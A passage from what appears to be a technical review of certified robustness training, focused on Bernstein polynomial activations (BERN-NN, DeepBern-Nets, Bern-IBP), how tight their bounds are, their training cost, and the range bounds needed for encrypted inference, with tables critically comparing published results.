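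Each AD-CERT training step takes about as long as IBP and a PGD attack together, plus one evaluation of the teacher. The teacher must also be trained, and adversarial training at 2/255 took 7.8 hours in *CTBENCH*, not much less than the 10 hours for MTL-IBP.

The student's standard accuracy is 9.5 points below the teacher's at a radius of 2/255 and almost 20 points below at 8/255 (53.69% compared with 73.55%).

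On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy has risen from 60.7% with COLT to 65.08% with AD-CERT. At 8/255, Shi and colleagues averaged 34.42% with IBP in 2021, and five years of new losses, tuning and teachers have added less than 1.5 points. SortNet is 4.5 points ahead of AD-CERT at 8/255 but far behind at smaller radii. Its architecture guarantees that no output can change by more than the largest change to an input value, so its robustness doesn't depend on a training loss to keep intervals narrow.

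## 2022 to 2024: polynomial activations that need bounds at every layer

Like SortNet's designers, a group at the University of California, Irvine, changed the network itself, but they changed only its activations, replacing the ReLU with a learnable polynomial whose coefficients give bounds on its range. They had earlier used the same kind of polynomial to bound ordinary ReLU networks after training.

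### Curved bounds for ReLU networks

In *BERN-NN*, Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues (2022) enclose a ReLU between two curves instead of two straight lines. Their upper curve on an interval [l, u] is a Bernstein polynomial of order L, which blends the ReLU's values at L + 1 equally spaced points. At order 1 this is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), the top edge of the triangle. Higher-order polynomials bend down towards the ReLU without crossing it. The gap is widest at z = 0, so shifting the upper curve down by its value there gives a valid lower curve.

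On the interval [−6, 10], the area between the curves is 37.5 at order 2, 28.1 at order 3 and 16.9 at order 8. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues list an area of 80 for both the triangle and the zonotope, which overstates the gain from using the curves. The triangle has area |l|u/2 = 30, Fast-Lin's parallel lines enclose 60 and CROWN's lines enclose 48. The curves therefore enclose less area than either pair of lines at order 2, but less than the triangle only from order 3.

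BERN-NN carries two polynomials in the input variables, one above and one below each neuron:

1. Combine the polynomials of the previous layer according to the weights. For an upper bound, use the upper polynomial where the weight is positive and the lower one where it is negative.
2. Use the coefficients of the result to find an interval [l, u] for the neuron's input.
3. Draw the two curves on that interval and substitute the neuron's polynomials into them.

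Like linear bounds, these polynomials record how each neuron depends on the inputs, but substituting one polynomial into another multiplies their orders. With curves of order 2, three hidden layers give order 8 in every input variable, and a polynomial of order 8 in d variables has 9ᵈ coefficients. That is 81 for two inputs, 531,441 for six, and a 749-digit number for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. BERN-NN can reduce the order to 1 every few layers, but this loosens the bounds and still leaves 2ᵈ coefficients.

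Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues therefore tested small networks that control physical systems. The table compares BERN-NN at order 2 with α-CROWN and symbolic interval analysis (SIA), a faster method based on lines. Looseness here is the average gap between the upper and lower bounds over the input box.

| Inputs and hidden layers | SIA, gap | α-CROWN, gap | BERN-NN, gap | α-CROWN, seconds | BERN-NN, seconds |
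|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 20 + 20 neurons | 2.54 | 3.10 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 0.84 |
| 2 inputs, 20 + 20 neurons | 6.05 | 5.50 | 5.40 | 3.49 | 1.30 |
| 2 inputs, 20 + 20 neurons | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 3.54 | 1.09 |
| 3 inputs, 20 + 20 neurons | 9.41 | 17.04 | 6.21 | 3.13 | 1.15 |
| 3 inputs, 100 + 100 neurons | 53.38 | 77.72 | 35.85 | 3.80 | 41.70 |
| 4 inputs, 20 + 20 + 20 neurons | 2.03 | 2.40 | 1.38 | 4.10 | 3.25 |

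BERN-NN has the smallest gap on five of the six networks, but it takes eleven times as long as α-CROWN on the largest. SIA takes at most 0.02 seconds on every network. α-CROWN is looser than SIA on four networks, which is odd because α-CROWN adjusts its lines to each input. The comparison may therefore understate how tight its bounds can be.

### A version that needs less memory

In 2024, *BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, changed how the program stores the polynomials. Each term is a product of powers of single variables, so the program stores one short row of coefficients per variable for each term instead of the full table. A polynomial of order m in d variables with T terms then takes dT(m + 1) numbers instead of (m + 1)ᵈ. The reduction in memory disappears if the number of terms grows exponentially, which can happen in the worst case.

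Both programs were tested on random five-layer networks with 25 neurons per hidden layer. With 10 gigabytes of GPU memory, BERN-NN ran out of memory at 6 inputs, while the new version could handle 25. With 20 gigabytes, the limits were 8 and 47.

The new version also improves the lower curve by using whichever of 0, z and the parabola z(z − l)/(u − l) leaves the smallest area between the curve and the ReLU. On [−6, 10] this is the parabola, and the enclosed area at order 2 falls from 37.5 to 26.7, which is smaller than the triangle's area.

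The gain in the final bounds was less consistent. Fatnassi and colleagues repeated the test on the six control networks, measuring the output interval instead of the average gap. In their table, the new version gave the most accurate bounds on only three of the six networks, although they write that it always did. The original BERN-NN beat both SIA and α-CROWN on one network, compared with five in the earlier test. A certificate depends on the output interval, so the later test is more relevant.

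Even 47 inputs are far fewer than the pixels in a small image, and these programs bound the network only once, after training. Using them at every training step is infeasible for image classifiers.

### Putting the polynomial into the network

Much of BERN-NN's computation goes into approximating the ReLU and then substituting polynomials into one another. Khedr and Shoukry, who had also worked on BERN-NN, avoid both steps in *DeepBern-Nets* (2023) by making the activation a polynomial. They bound each activation separately, so the polynomials' orders never multiply.

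Let z be the input to a neuron, and suppose it lies in the interval [l, u]. Its position within the interval is

t = (z − l)/(u − l),

which runs from 0 at l to 1 at u. The Bernstein basis of order n consists of the n + 1 polynomials

bₖ(z) = C(n, k) tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, …, n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For order 2, they are (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t². The activation is

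σ(z) = c₀b₀(z) + c₁b₁(z) + … + cₙbₙ(z),

and training adjusts the coefficients c₀, …, cₙ of every neuron along with the weights.

On [l, u] the basis polynomials are never negative and add up to 1, so the activation is a weighted average of its coefficients. The weight shifts from c₀ towards cₙ as z moves from l to u, and the activation equals c₀ at l and cₙ at u. Any polynomial of order n can be written this way, so the basis doesn't restrict what the activation can compute.

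A higher order can let a network represent a function with fewer parameters. *BeFit* (2026), which uses Bernstein activations on small sensor devices, cites a result that, for functions with bounded slope, the approximation error of a Bernstein network of order N and depth D falls in proportion to N⁻ᴰ. This rate is exponential in the depth, compared with a polynomial rate for ReLU networks.

### Why the network needs its bounds to run

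Unlike a ReLU network, a Bernstein network needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron before its output is defined, because the same coefficients describe different functions on different intervals.

With coefficients (1, −1, 1), the activation is (1 − t)² − 2t(1 − t) + t² = (1 − 2t)². On [−1, 1], t = (z + 1)/2, so the activation equals z², and an input of z = 1 gives 1. On [−2, 2], it equals z²/4, and the same input gives 0.25.

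The interval must also contain every value that z can take. Outside it, some of the weights in the average become negative, so the coefficients no longer limit the output. With the coefficients above on [−1, 1], an input of 2 gives an output of 4. New images could produce values of z outside a range estimated from training images, so Khedr and Shoukry compute sound limits by bound propagation. This requires only the range of the network's inputs, which for images is usually [0, 1] per pixel.

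### One training step

Every training step computes the intervals afresh:

1. Start with the box that contains all possible inputs, such as [0, 1] for every pixel.
2. At an affine layer, apply the interval rule of IBP to get limits for the layer's outputs.
3. At a Bernstein layer, store the incoming limits as each neuron's l and u. The outgoing limits are the smallest and largest of the neuron's coefficients.
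4. Pass the batch of images through each layer in the ordinary way, using the stored l and u.
5. Compute the loss and its gradients, then update the weights, biases and coefficients.

After training, the network uses the stored limits for every new input. Each training step computes the bounds before updating the weights, so a finished network needs one last propagation to make the stored limits match its final weights.

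Steps 2 and 3 process a single box for the whole input domain, regardless of batch size. Khedr and Shoukry used batches of 512 for certified training on MNIST. IBP takes two matrix multiplications per affine layer, so at each layer the domain box adds 2 vector-matrix multiplications to the 512 that the images need. By that count the extra work should be tiny, but Khedr and Shoukry measured overheads from 0.2 to 5.

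Training a Bernstein network to be robust requires a robust loss, which depends on the allowed perturbations of each image. Certified training therefore propagates a box for every image in the batch, in addition to the domain box that the network needs to run. That makes 513 boxes for a batch of 512 images. As in earlier certified training, Khedr and Shoukry mix the ordinary and robust losses and give the robust loss more weight as training goes on.

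### What the domain box does to the network

Recomputing l and u at every step also rescales each neuron's input, somewhat like batch normalisation. If all the weights into a neuron double, z − l and u − l double, and t doesn't change. Adding a bias moves z, l and u by the same amount, so a bias just before a Bernstein activation has no effect.

The domain intervals don't grow rapidly with depth as they can in a ReLU network. The bounds after a Bernstein layer are its smallest and largest coefficients, however wide the incoming interval was, so looseness from earlier layers doesn't carry past that layer, at least for the domain intervals.

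But a loose interval changes the function a Bernstein network computes, whereas in a ReLU network it weakens only the proof or the training signal. If a neuron's actual inputs stay near the middle of [l, u], the neuron uses only a short piece of its curve, which may be almost straight. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) compares the width of a neuron's interval with the standard deviation of its values on random inputs. The width is larger by a factor between √12 and √(12d), where d is the number of inputs to the network. For 784 pixels the upper end is 97, so the standard deviation could be as little as 1% of the width. It should be larger than this for real images, because neighbouring pixels are similar.

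### Bounding an activation by its coefficients

A weighted average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers it averages. For every z in [l, u],

min cₖ ≤ σ(z) ≤ max cₖ.

This property is called range enclosure. Finding the smallest and largest of n + 1 numbers takes O(n) operations and doesn't require a search for turning points.

The bound is exact when the smallest and largest coefficients are c₀ and cₙ, because the activation reaches those values at the ends of the interval. It can be loose when the smallest or largest is one of the other coefficients. For z² on [−1, 1], the coefficients (1, −1, 1) give the interval [−1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1] because the middle coefficient lowers the curve only to 0.

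A standard IBP program that doesn't know about range enclosure could bound each basis term separately. In this example, (1 − t)² and t² each lie in [0, 1], and 2t(1 − t) lies in [0, 0.5]. With coefficients 1, −1 and 1, the sum lies in

[0, 1] + [−0.5, 0] + [0, 1] = [−0.5, 2].

The terms cannot all reach their extremes at the same t, so this interval is 2.5 times as wide as the true range. Range enclosure gives an interval of width 2. Neither interval contains the other, and taking the tighter limit on each side gives [−0.5, 1].

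Khedr and Shoukry give the example of z³ + z² − z + 1 on [0, 1]. Its order-3 Bernstein coefficients are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2, which give the interval [0.667, 2]. Its true minimum is 0.815, at z = 1/3.

The limits stored during training may already be enough to prove a property that must hold on the whole input domain. They are far too wide to prove robustness at one image, which concerns a much smaller box of inputs.

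### Finding coefficients for a smaller interval

Subdivision computes the coefficients of the same polynomial on part of its interval. To split [l, u] at α, it sets τ = (α − l)/(u − l) and replaces each pair of neighbouring coefficients p and q with (1 − τ)p + τq, which leaves one fewer number. It repeats this step until one number remains. The original coefficients form the top row, and each step adds a row below. The first numbers in the rows, read from the top down, are the coefficients for the left part, and the last numbers, read from the bottom up, are those for the right part.

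Splitting z² at 0, the middle of [−1, 1], gives τ = 1/2 and these rows:

| Row | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Start | 1, −1, 1 |
| After one round | 0, 0 |
| After two rounds | 0 |

The coefficients are (1, 0, 0) on [−1, 0] and (0, 0, 1) on [0, 1]. Both give the range [0, 1], so the combined bound is now exact.

A split at order n takes n(n + 1)/2 averages, which is 3 for order 2 and 55 for order 10. Cutting off both ends of an interval takes two splits. Doubling the order roughly quadruples this work, whereas the work for range enclosure alone doubles. The new coefficients are averages of the old ones, so a smaller interval never gives a wider bound.

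The error shrinks quickly as the interval gets smaller. On [−w, w], the coefficients of z² are w², −w² and w², so the lower limit is w² below the true minimum of 0. Halving the interval divides this error by four. On an interval that doesn't contain a turning point, the error may be zero. For the order-3 polynomial above, the coefficients on [0.6, 0.8] rise steadily from 0.976 to 1.352, so these two values are the exact minimum and maximum.

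### Bern-IBP and the looseness it leaves

Khedr and Shoukry combine these steps into Bern-IBP, which bounds a Bernstein network on the box around one image. At each affine layer, it uses the ordinary interval rule. At each activation, it uses subdivision to get coefficients for the neuron's smaller interval within the stored [l, u] and takes their minimum and maximum. *RampoNN* (2025) uses DeepBern-Nets to search for weaknesses in physical control systems because these bounds take little computation.

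Bern-IBP makes polynomial activations practical to bound, but it treats affine layers the same way IBP does, and those layers are the main source of IBP's looseness.

The two-neuron network shows this if z² replaces both ReLUs. With x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], each neuron's input lies in [−2, 2], and the output is

(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂²,

which covers [0, 4]. Range enclosure gives [−4, 4] for each neuron and [−8, 8] for the output. Splitting both activations at 0 makes their ranges exact, [0, 4], but the output interval is still [0, 8], twice the true width. The propagation tightness is 0.5, the same as with ReLUs.

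Khedr and Shoukry report that Bern-IBP is far tighter than IBP, comparing the two on the same Bernstein networks. This comparison measures the benefit of using the coefficients rather than treating the polynomial as a series of separate operations. It doesn't show that replacing ReLUs makes bounds tighter. Training could still lead Bernstein networks to weights that suit interval bounds better, but this would have to be measured, because it doesn't follow from range enclosure.

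Albool and Shoukry later addressed both kinds of looseness. They split each activation's interval in half to tighten its range. They also enclose the activation between parallel lines and carry these back to the input, as CROWN does. The coefficients also give the height of the lines without a search. Carrying the lines back lets terms with opposite signs cancel across layers, but it requires the matrix products that IBP avoids.

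### Whether the gradients stay bounded

Polynomial activations had a reputation for unstable training. In the usual power form,

w₀ + w₁z + … + wₙzⁿ,

the last term has slope nwₙzⁿ⁻¹. At order 10 and z = 2, that is 5,120 times wₙ. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so gradients can quickly become too large to use.

Khedr and Shoukry state that a Bernstein activation of any order satisfies

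|σ′(z)| ≤ 2n max|cₖ|.

At order 10, the slope would then be at most 20 times the largest coefficient, for any z. They also show that the output changes by at most 1 for each unit change in a coefficient, because the basis polynomials lie between 0 and 1. *Bern2Edge* (2026) and *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (2026) repeat the claim that Bernstein activations train stably where other polynomials do not.

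The bound on the slope is missing a factor. Albool and Shoukry give the full derivative formula,

σ′(z) = n/(u − l) × Σ (cₖ₊₁ − cₖ)b̃ₖ(z),

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and b̃ₖ are the basis polynomials of order n − 1. They again form a weighted average, and neighbouring coefficients differ by at most 2 max|cₖ|. Hence

|σ′(z)| ≤ 2n max|cₖ|/(u − l).

*DeepBern-Nets* leaves out the factor 1/(u − l) when it proves its bound on the slope, and this omission is correct only when the interval has width 1. The stated bound still holds on wider intervals but is larger than necessary, and it can fail on narrower ones. For example, the coefficients (1, −1, 1) on [−0.1, 0.1] describe 100z², whose slope reaches 20 at z = 0.1. The stated bound is 4, and the corrected bound is exactly 20. Khedr and Shoukry's 2024 AAAI conference version contains the same statement.

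Intervals narrower than 1 can occur from the start of training. Khedr and Shoukry draw the initial coefficients of a layer with m neurons from a normal distribution with variance 1/m. If the next layer draws its weights uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m, a common default, its intervals have an average width of about 0.85 at order 2 and 1.6 at order 10. In a wide layer, the initial coefficients are small enough that the slopes are small too, but the stated bound doesn't guarantee that the slopes stay small.

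Much of the protection against large gradients comes from rescaling the input to t, rather than from the Bernstein basis. If the input stays in [0, 1], the slope of a polynomial in power form is at most n(n + 1)/2 times its largest coefficient. At order 10 that factor is 55, compared with 20 for the Bernstein form and 5,120 for the single unscaled term z^10 at z = 2. Both forms need sound bounds on z to keep t in that range.

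Khedr and Shoukry suggest penalising large coefficients to control the gradients. This may have little effect in hidden layers, because one layer's coefficients set the width of the next layer's intervals. Halving all of a layer's coefficients halves its slopes, but it also halves the width of the next layer's intervals, which doubles the slopes there, so the gradient through the two layers stays the same.

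## 2023 to 2026: measured cost and looseness as polynomial order and depth grow

Khedr and Shoukry report an overhead of between 0.2 and 5 for computing the bounds l and u, depending on the order of the activations and the size of the network. Based on the operation count, one extra box per step should take almost no time, which is hard to reconcile with this range.

### What the overhead of 0.2 to 5 includes

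They timed training epochs on MNIST for three architectures at increasing orders and plotted the times without listing the values. They don't state the baseline for the range, but it is probably the ReLU network with the same architecture that also appears in the plot. Apart from its bounds, a Bernstein network differs from that baseline because it has to evaluate a polynomial at every neuron, where a ReLU network takes a maximum, and it has n + 1 extra coefficients per neuron to train.

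The published parameter counts allow a rough estimate of how the work divides. The smallest convolutional network for MNIST has 190,426 parameters at order 4 and 219,250 at order 10. Each neuron gains one coefficient per order, so the network has 4,804 neurons. The remaining parameters match a network with 4 × 4 filters, whose affine layers need about 610,000 multiplications per image. Evaluating an order-10 activation in the obvious way takes roughly 50 multiplications. For a batch of 512 images, one forward pass then needs:

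| Computation | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Affine layers, all images | 312 million |
| Polynomials, all images | about 120 million |
| Affine layers, domain box | 1.2 million |
| Smallest and largest coefficients | none, but about 96,000 comparisons |

By this count, computing the bounds takes about 0.3% of the arithmetic. In a small network, it could still take a noticeable share of the time. Starting a GPU operation takes about as long for one box as for 512 images, and the interval rule needs several operations per layer where the ordinary pass needs one or two.

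The measured times are consistent with this. For the larger architectures, training time grew roughly linearly with the order, as expected if evaluating and storing the n + 1 basis values of each neuron takes most of the extra time. The smallest architecture did not follow the linear trend, perhaps because fixed delays dominate there. Timing the same networks with l and u held constant would show how much of the extra time goes to computing bounds, but Khedr and Shoukry report no such run. Their figure is best read as the extra time needed to use Bernstein activations, and computing the bounds is probably a small part of it.

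Computing bounds in certified training requires subdivision for every image, and the number of averages this takes grows with the square of the order n. The measured time grew only about linearly. A GPU can compute all the averages in a round at once, so only the n rounds per cut have to run in sequence. The ReLU baseline in this test used CROWN-IBP, which takes 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP.

### Bounds as the order rises

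To measure looseness, Khedr and Shoukry trained MNIST networks with five hidden layers on PGD attacks, using polynomial orders from 2 to 6. They computed a lower bound on the margin between the true class and the closest wrong class with both Bern-IBP and a standard IBP program that treats each polynomial as a series of separate operations. A positive bound certifies the image. The table gives the median bound over the test images.

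| Order | IBP, ε = 0.001 | Bern-IBP, ε = 0.001 | IBP, ε = 0.01 | Bern-IBP, ε = 0.01 | IBP, ε = 0.1 | Bern-IBP, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.38 | 6.54 | −23.6 | 0.43 | −47.3 | 0.19 |
| 3 | −31.0 | 7.07 | −145 | −0.03 | −2 × 10⁸ | −104.8 |
| 4 | −106 | 6.90 | −1,584 | −0.10 | −2 × 10²⁰ | −8.36 |
| 5 | −404 | 7.17 | −2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.96 | −∞ | −7.93 |
| 6 | −2,335 | 7.22 | −1 × 10²⁴ | 1.56 | −∞ | −42.4 |

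The −∞ entries are values too large in magnitude for the computer's number format. IBP produces them because its intervals can extend beyond [l, u], where the polynomial grows like the nth power of t. At order 6, if t can reach 10, values can grow to around 10⁶ after one layer, around 10³⁶ after two, and beyond the largest 32-bit floating-point number after three.

Bern-IBP cannot fail this way, because its interval for one image always lies inside the stored interval for the whole input domain, and is usually much narrower. At the first layer, a perturbation of ε covers at most a fraction 2ε of the domain interval [l, u], whatever the weights, because both widths are proportional to |W|. Each Bernstein layer of order n can multiply this fraction by at most n, since the n + 1 new coefficients have n gaps between them, each at most that fraction of the full coefficient range. After L layers,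 the fraction is at most 2εnᴸ, and never more than 1. For ε = 0.001 and five layers, this limits the fraction to 6.4% at order 2, but at order 6 the formula exceeds 1 and gives no useful guarantee.

Khedr and Shoukry write that Bern-IBP's bounds remain precise at higher orders and larger radii. The table supports this claim at the two small radii, but at ε = 0.1 the median bound is negative for every order above 2, and the worst result is at order 3. A negative bound isn't necessarily loose, because the true margin may also be negative. Khedr and Shoukry did not measure the true margins or the propagation tightness.

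The columns probably describe different networks as well, one trained for each radius. At order 2, the median Bern-IBP bound improves from −4.14 at ε = 0.04 to 0.19 at ε = 0.1, but on a single network a larger box can never give a better bound. Differences between orders therefore also reflect differences in what each network learned.

### Certifying networks trained only on attacks

Certified accuracy gives a better idea of the remaining looseness because it can be compared with accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit on it. Khedr and Shoukry made this comparison for four kinds of network trained with 100-step PGD. The standard IBP program certified no images for any of them.

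| Data, parameters and order | Radius | Certified by Bern-IBP | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 190,000, order 4 | 0.01 | 88.69% | 95.97% |
| | 0.03 | 72.12% | 92.53% |
| | 0.1 | 65.22% | 75.27% |
| MNIST, 906,000, order 2 | 0.01 | 80.21% | 95.42% |
| | 0.03 | 56.49% | 90.57% |
| | 0.1 | 72.35% | 78.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 259,000, order 6 | 1/255 | 27.74% | 33.53% |
| | 2/255 | 33.49% | 35.81% |
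| CIFAR-10, 1.24 million, order 4 | 1/255 | 28.55% | 42.86% |
| | 2/255 | 14.70% | 36.73% |

The two columns differ by 2 to 34 points. Bern-IBP took 1.4 to 4.5 seconds per setting, always less than the IBP program. In *CTBENCH*, by contrast, even branch and bound certified none of the images tested on ReLU networks trained against attacks.

Bernstein networks trained on attacks therefore seem much easier to certify, but they were much less accurate. The two CIFAR-10 networks classified 46.77% and 54.66% of the unperturbed images correctly, whereas the attack-trained ReLU network in the earlier tightness comparison reached 81.2% at 2/255. Networks that give up this much accuracy tend to be easier to certify whatever their activations. Khedr and Shoukry did not train a ReLU network the same way, so the effect of the activation alone is unknown.

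The closest DeepBern-Nets comes to a controlled comparison is an experiment on a simulated quadrotor drone with six state variables. The paper trains a ReLU controller and a Bernstein controller with the same data and architecture, then computes the set of states the drone could reach over six steps. Bern-IBP overestimated the volume of this set much less for the Bernstein controller than CROWN and α-CROWN did for the ReLU controller. This is evidence that changing the activation can tighten bounds, although a controller with six inputs is far easier to bound than an image classifier.

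### Certified training and a withdrawn claim

For certified training, Khedr and Shoukry compared their results with the best published figures for ReLU networks in a benchmark by Linyi Li, Tao Xie and Bo Li. They kept the benchmark's architectures and chose a polynomial order for each. Each cell below gives the Bernstein network's certified accuracy, followed by the ReLU network's.

| Network | Orders, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
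|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 hidden layers | 4 and 3 | 72%, 68% | 31%, 25% | 38%, 33% | 28%, 27% |
| Dense, 3 hidden layers | 8 and 3 | 86%, 85% | 57%, 54% | 39%, 37% | 26%, 25% |
| Dense, 7 hidden layers | 10 and 10 | 80%, 80% | 51%, 22% | 36%, 32% | 31%, 30% |
| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 10 and 12 | 95%, 95% | 82%, 88% | 45%, 46% | 31%, 34% |
| Convolutional, 5 hidden layers | 4 and 8 | 95%, 94% | 77%, 85% | 49%, 49% | 37%, 35% |
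| Convolutional, 6 hidden layers | 2 and 7 | 87%, 89% | 72%, 87% | 38%, 51% | 32%, 38% |

Bernstein activations did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons on dense networks and tied in the other. On convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, they did better in two comparisons, tied in two and did worse in eight. On the largest convolutional network, they did worse at every radius, by up to 15 points.

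The benchmark uses a fixed number of epochs and does not increase ε gradually, which puts ReLU networks at a disadvantage. Without this warm-up, their intervals can explode, which may be why the dense ReLU network with seven hidden layers certified only 22% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Bern-IBP may need a warm-up less because its intervals cannot grow beyond the domain intervals. Khedr and Shoukry trained for 100 epochs, adding the robust loss after 10 ordinary epochs on MNIST or 20 on CIFAR-10 and then raising its weight.

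Khedr and Shoukry claim state-of-the-art certified accuracy in the abstract of their 2023 preprint. In the 2024 AAAI version, they dropped that claim and wrote that they don't claim the best results on these datasets, which usually require very long training and elaborate schedules, but only comparable results in a controlled setup. One sentence calling the results state of the art remains in the revised version, next to the same table.

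The weaker claim fits the numbers better. On MNIST at 0.3, the best Bernstein network certified 82% of the images, while *CTBENCH* reached 93.80% with plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best Bernstein network certified 49% and IBP 55.99%. At 8/255, the Bernstein network's 37% and the benchmark's 38% exceed every ReLU result in the later studies, so the test conditions may have differed and comparisons across papers need care.

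### What wide intervals do to the network

When a domain interval is loose, real inputs cover only a short piece of the activation's curve, and that piece can shrink from one layer to the next.

In a dense MNIST network with 100 neurons per hidden layer, random normal weights and independent inputs distributed uniformly over [0, 1], the standard deviation of a first-layer neuron's input is about 1.3% of the width of [l, u]. If each activation is a straight line from its smallest coefficient to its largest, the standard deviation of its output is the same percentage of the coefficient range. The next affine layer adds 100 of these outputs. Their variations partly cancel while the interval widths add up, so the percentage falls by a factor of 8 with each layer, to 0.16% at the second and 0.02% at the third.

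The extra coefficients have little effect over such a short stretch. A higher order can make the curve steeper and so spread the values out again, but at the middle of the interval an order-10 activation can be at most 2.5 times as steep as the straight line, which doesn't make up for a factor of 8. The spread should shrink more slowly in practice than in this example, because training can help by changing the weights and the pixels of real images vary together.

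Wide intervals also weaken the gradients. Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Neurons to Deep Approximators*, consider activations whose coefficients steadily rise or steadily fall, with neighbours at least δ apart. They show that the slope is then at least

nδ/(u − l)

everywhere on the interval. The guarantee rules out dead neurons, but it becomes worthless as u − l grows. They conclude that a deep Bernstein network needs narrow intervals.

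### Fixed intervals instead of computed ones

Albool and colleagues get narrow intervals without computing any bounds. They apply batch normalisation before each activation so that most values fall in a range [l, u], such as [−3, 3], then replace any value below l with l and any value above u with u. This clamping is needed because batch normalisation controls only the mean and spread over a batch, so an unusual input can still land far outside the range. Clamping makes the interval valid for every input, but it removes any difference between values beyond the same end.

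In the first version of the paper, l and u are inputs to the training procedure, and [−3, 3] appears only as an example. A later version with many more experiments again uses batch normalisation and clamping, but doesn't state the values of l and u. Neither version describes propagating bounds through the layers. The timings in the later version therefore cover evaluating and training Bernstein activations, but not the computation of l and u that Khedr and Shoukry's networks need.

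The later experiments use two sets of simulated particle collisions, HIGGS and SUSY, and cover orders from 3 to 25, depths from 5 to 150 layers and widths from 16 to 256 neurons. The table gives total training time on HIGGS in seconds. The number in brackets is the time per epoch relative to the ReLU network's, estimated from the average total times and the median numbers of epochs.

| Layers × width | ReLU | Order 3 | Order 9 | Order 15 | Order 25 |
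|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 16 | 233 | 445 (1.6) | 405 (1.5) | 339 (1.6) | 327 (1.5) |
| 5 × 256 | 440 | 531 (1.2) | 391 (1.3) | 488 (2.2) | 428 (1.6) |
| 50 × 256 | 1,981 | 2,143 (1.4) | 2,093 (1.6) | 3,041 (2.5) | 2,480 (2.1) |
| 150 × 256 | 7,723 | 6,616 (1.6) | 6,359 (1.8) | 9,358 (2.8) | 7,587 (2.3) |

The smallest Bernstein networks took about 1.5 to 2 times as long to train as their ReLU counterparts, but some of the deepest trained faster. With 150 layers of 256 neurons, the order-9 network took 18% less time than the ReLU network because its training stopped after about 25 epochs instead of 55.

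Albool and colleagues write that the relative overhead narrows as networks grow, because matrix multiplications take up more of the time. That holds for some of the total times, but not for the per-epoch estimates at orders 15 and 25, where the ratio is higher for the largest network than for the smallest. The order also doesn't reliably predict speed, since order 15 was slower than order 25 in the wide networks. Albool and colleagues don't explain this, but the cause is probably how the program uses the GPU, since order 15 requires less arithmetic.

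The deep networks on HIGGS saved training time by needing fewer epochs, but this saving was not general. Only 12 of the 80 Bernstein configurations with residual connections trained faster than ReLU on HIGGS, and none did on SUSY. Training stopped after 15 epochs without improvement in the validation score, so a network that overfits early also finishes early. The Bernstein networks reached lower training losses, by as much as 45% at order 25 in the largest network.

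These times come from a custom GPU program that computes the polynomial's derivative directly, which takes less time and memory than automatic differentiation. The largest Bernstein network still needed 14.1 gigabytes, compared with 9.2 for ReLU. If an optimised program without bound propagation can have an overhead of 1.8 per epoch, polynomial evaluation could account for much of the range that Khedr and Shoukry attributed to computing bounds.

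Depth remained a problem because a guaranteed lower limit on each layer's slope doesn't stop the product of many slopes from vanishing if each is below 1. The first version presents Bernstein activations as a replacement for residual connections, but the later version tests networks without those connections only up to 15 layers and cites vanishing gradients in deeper ones.

Extra depth also helped little on these data. A ReLU network with five layers of 256 neurons matched the HIGGS validation score of the 150-layer network and trained in 440 seconds. A five-layer Bernstein network of order 3, with half the width and 72,578 parameters, scored slightly higher than both and trained in 608 seconds. Albool and colleagues did not certify any of these networks, so their results don't show whether narrow, clamped intervals would lead to better certificates.

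### Computing the ranges once, after training

Networks that run on encrypted data also need valid intervals but can compute them only once. The CKKS encryption scheme lets a server compute on data it cannot read, as long as the computation uses only additions, multiplications and rotations of arrays. A polynomial must therefore replace each activation in a trained network, and it approximates the activation only on a fixed interval. Outside that interval the polynomial quickly diverges, so a single neuron whose input falls outside it can ruin the output. Practitioners usually estimate the intervals from sample data.

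*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable those estimates are. They took ranges from the MNIST digits and ran the network on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Of the unmodified USPS images, 5.18% pushed at least one neuron outside its range. They also searched for small rotations, shifts and noise that would cause such overflows.

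| Network | Accuracy, sampled ranges | Accuracy, certified ranges | Overflows found, sampled | Overflows found, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.80% | 97.80% | 12.30% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 69.54% | 69.50% | 0.10% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 77.28% | 75.13% | 46.70% | 0% |

Kern and colleagues compute certified ranges for the trained network one layer at a time. They bound each neuron's input over all possible inputs to the network, fit a polynomial to the activation on that interval, and include the largest fitting error when they bound the next layers. Because the weights no longer change, they can use α-CROWN, which would be far too slow to run at every training step. They also fit a separate polynomial for each neuron, which reduced the approximation error by a factor of at least 4.7 compared with using one shared interval per layer.

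Certified ranges are wider than sampled ones, so the network needs polynomials of higher order to stay accurate. The larger CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 77.28% before the conversion. With certified ranges and polynomials of order 119, this fell to 65.20%. Raising the order to 247 brought accuracy back up to 75.13%, but increased the time for encrypted evaluation from 167 to 191 seconds. To keep the ranges narrow, Kern and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the weights during training, which takes almost no extra computation.

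The bound calculation in a Bernstein network can't be postponed in the same way, but a slower, tighter calculation at the end of training could still help. Subdivision would then tighten the stored limits without changing the network's function, though it would not recover any accuracy lost to wide intervals during training.

Depth also limits the one-off calculation. Kern and colleagues expect their ranges to become loose on networks as deep as modern image classifiers, which would lower accuracy.

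## 2024 to 2026: bounding the parameters throughout a training run

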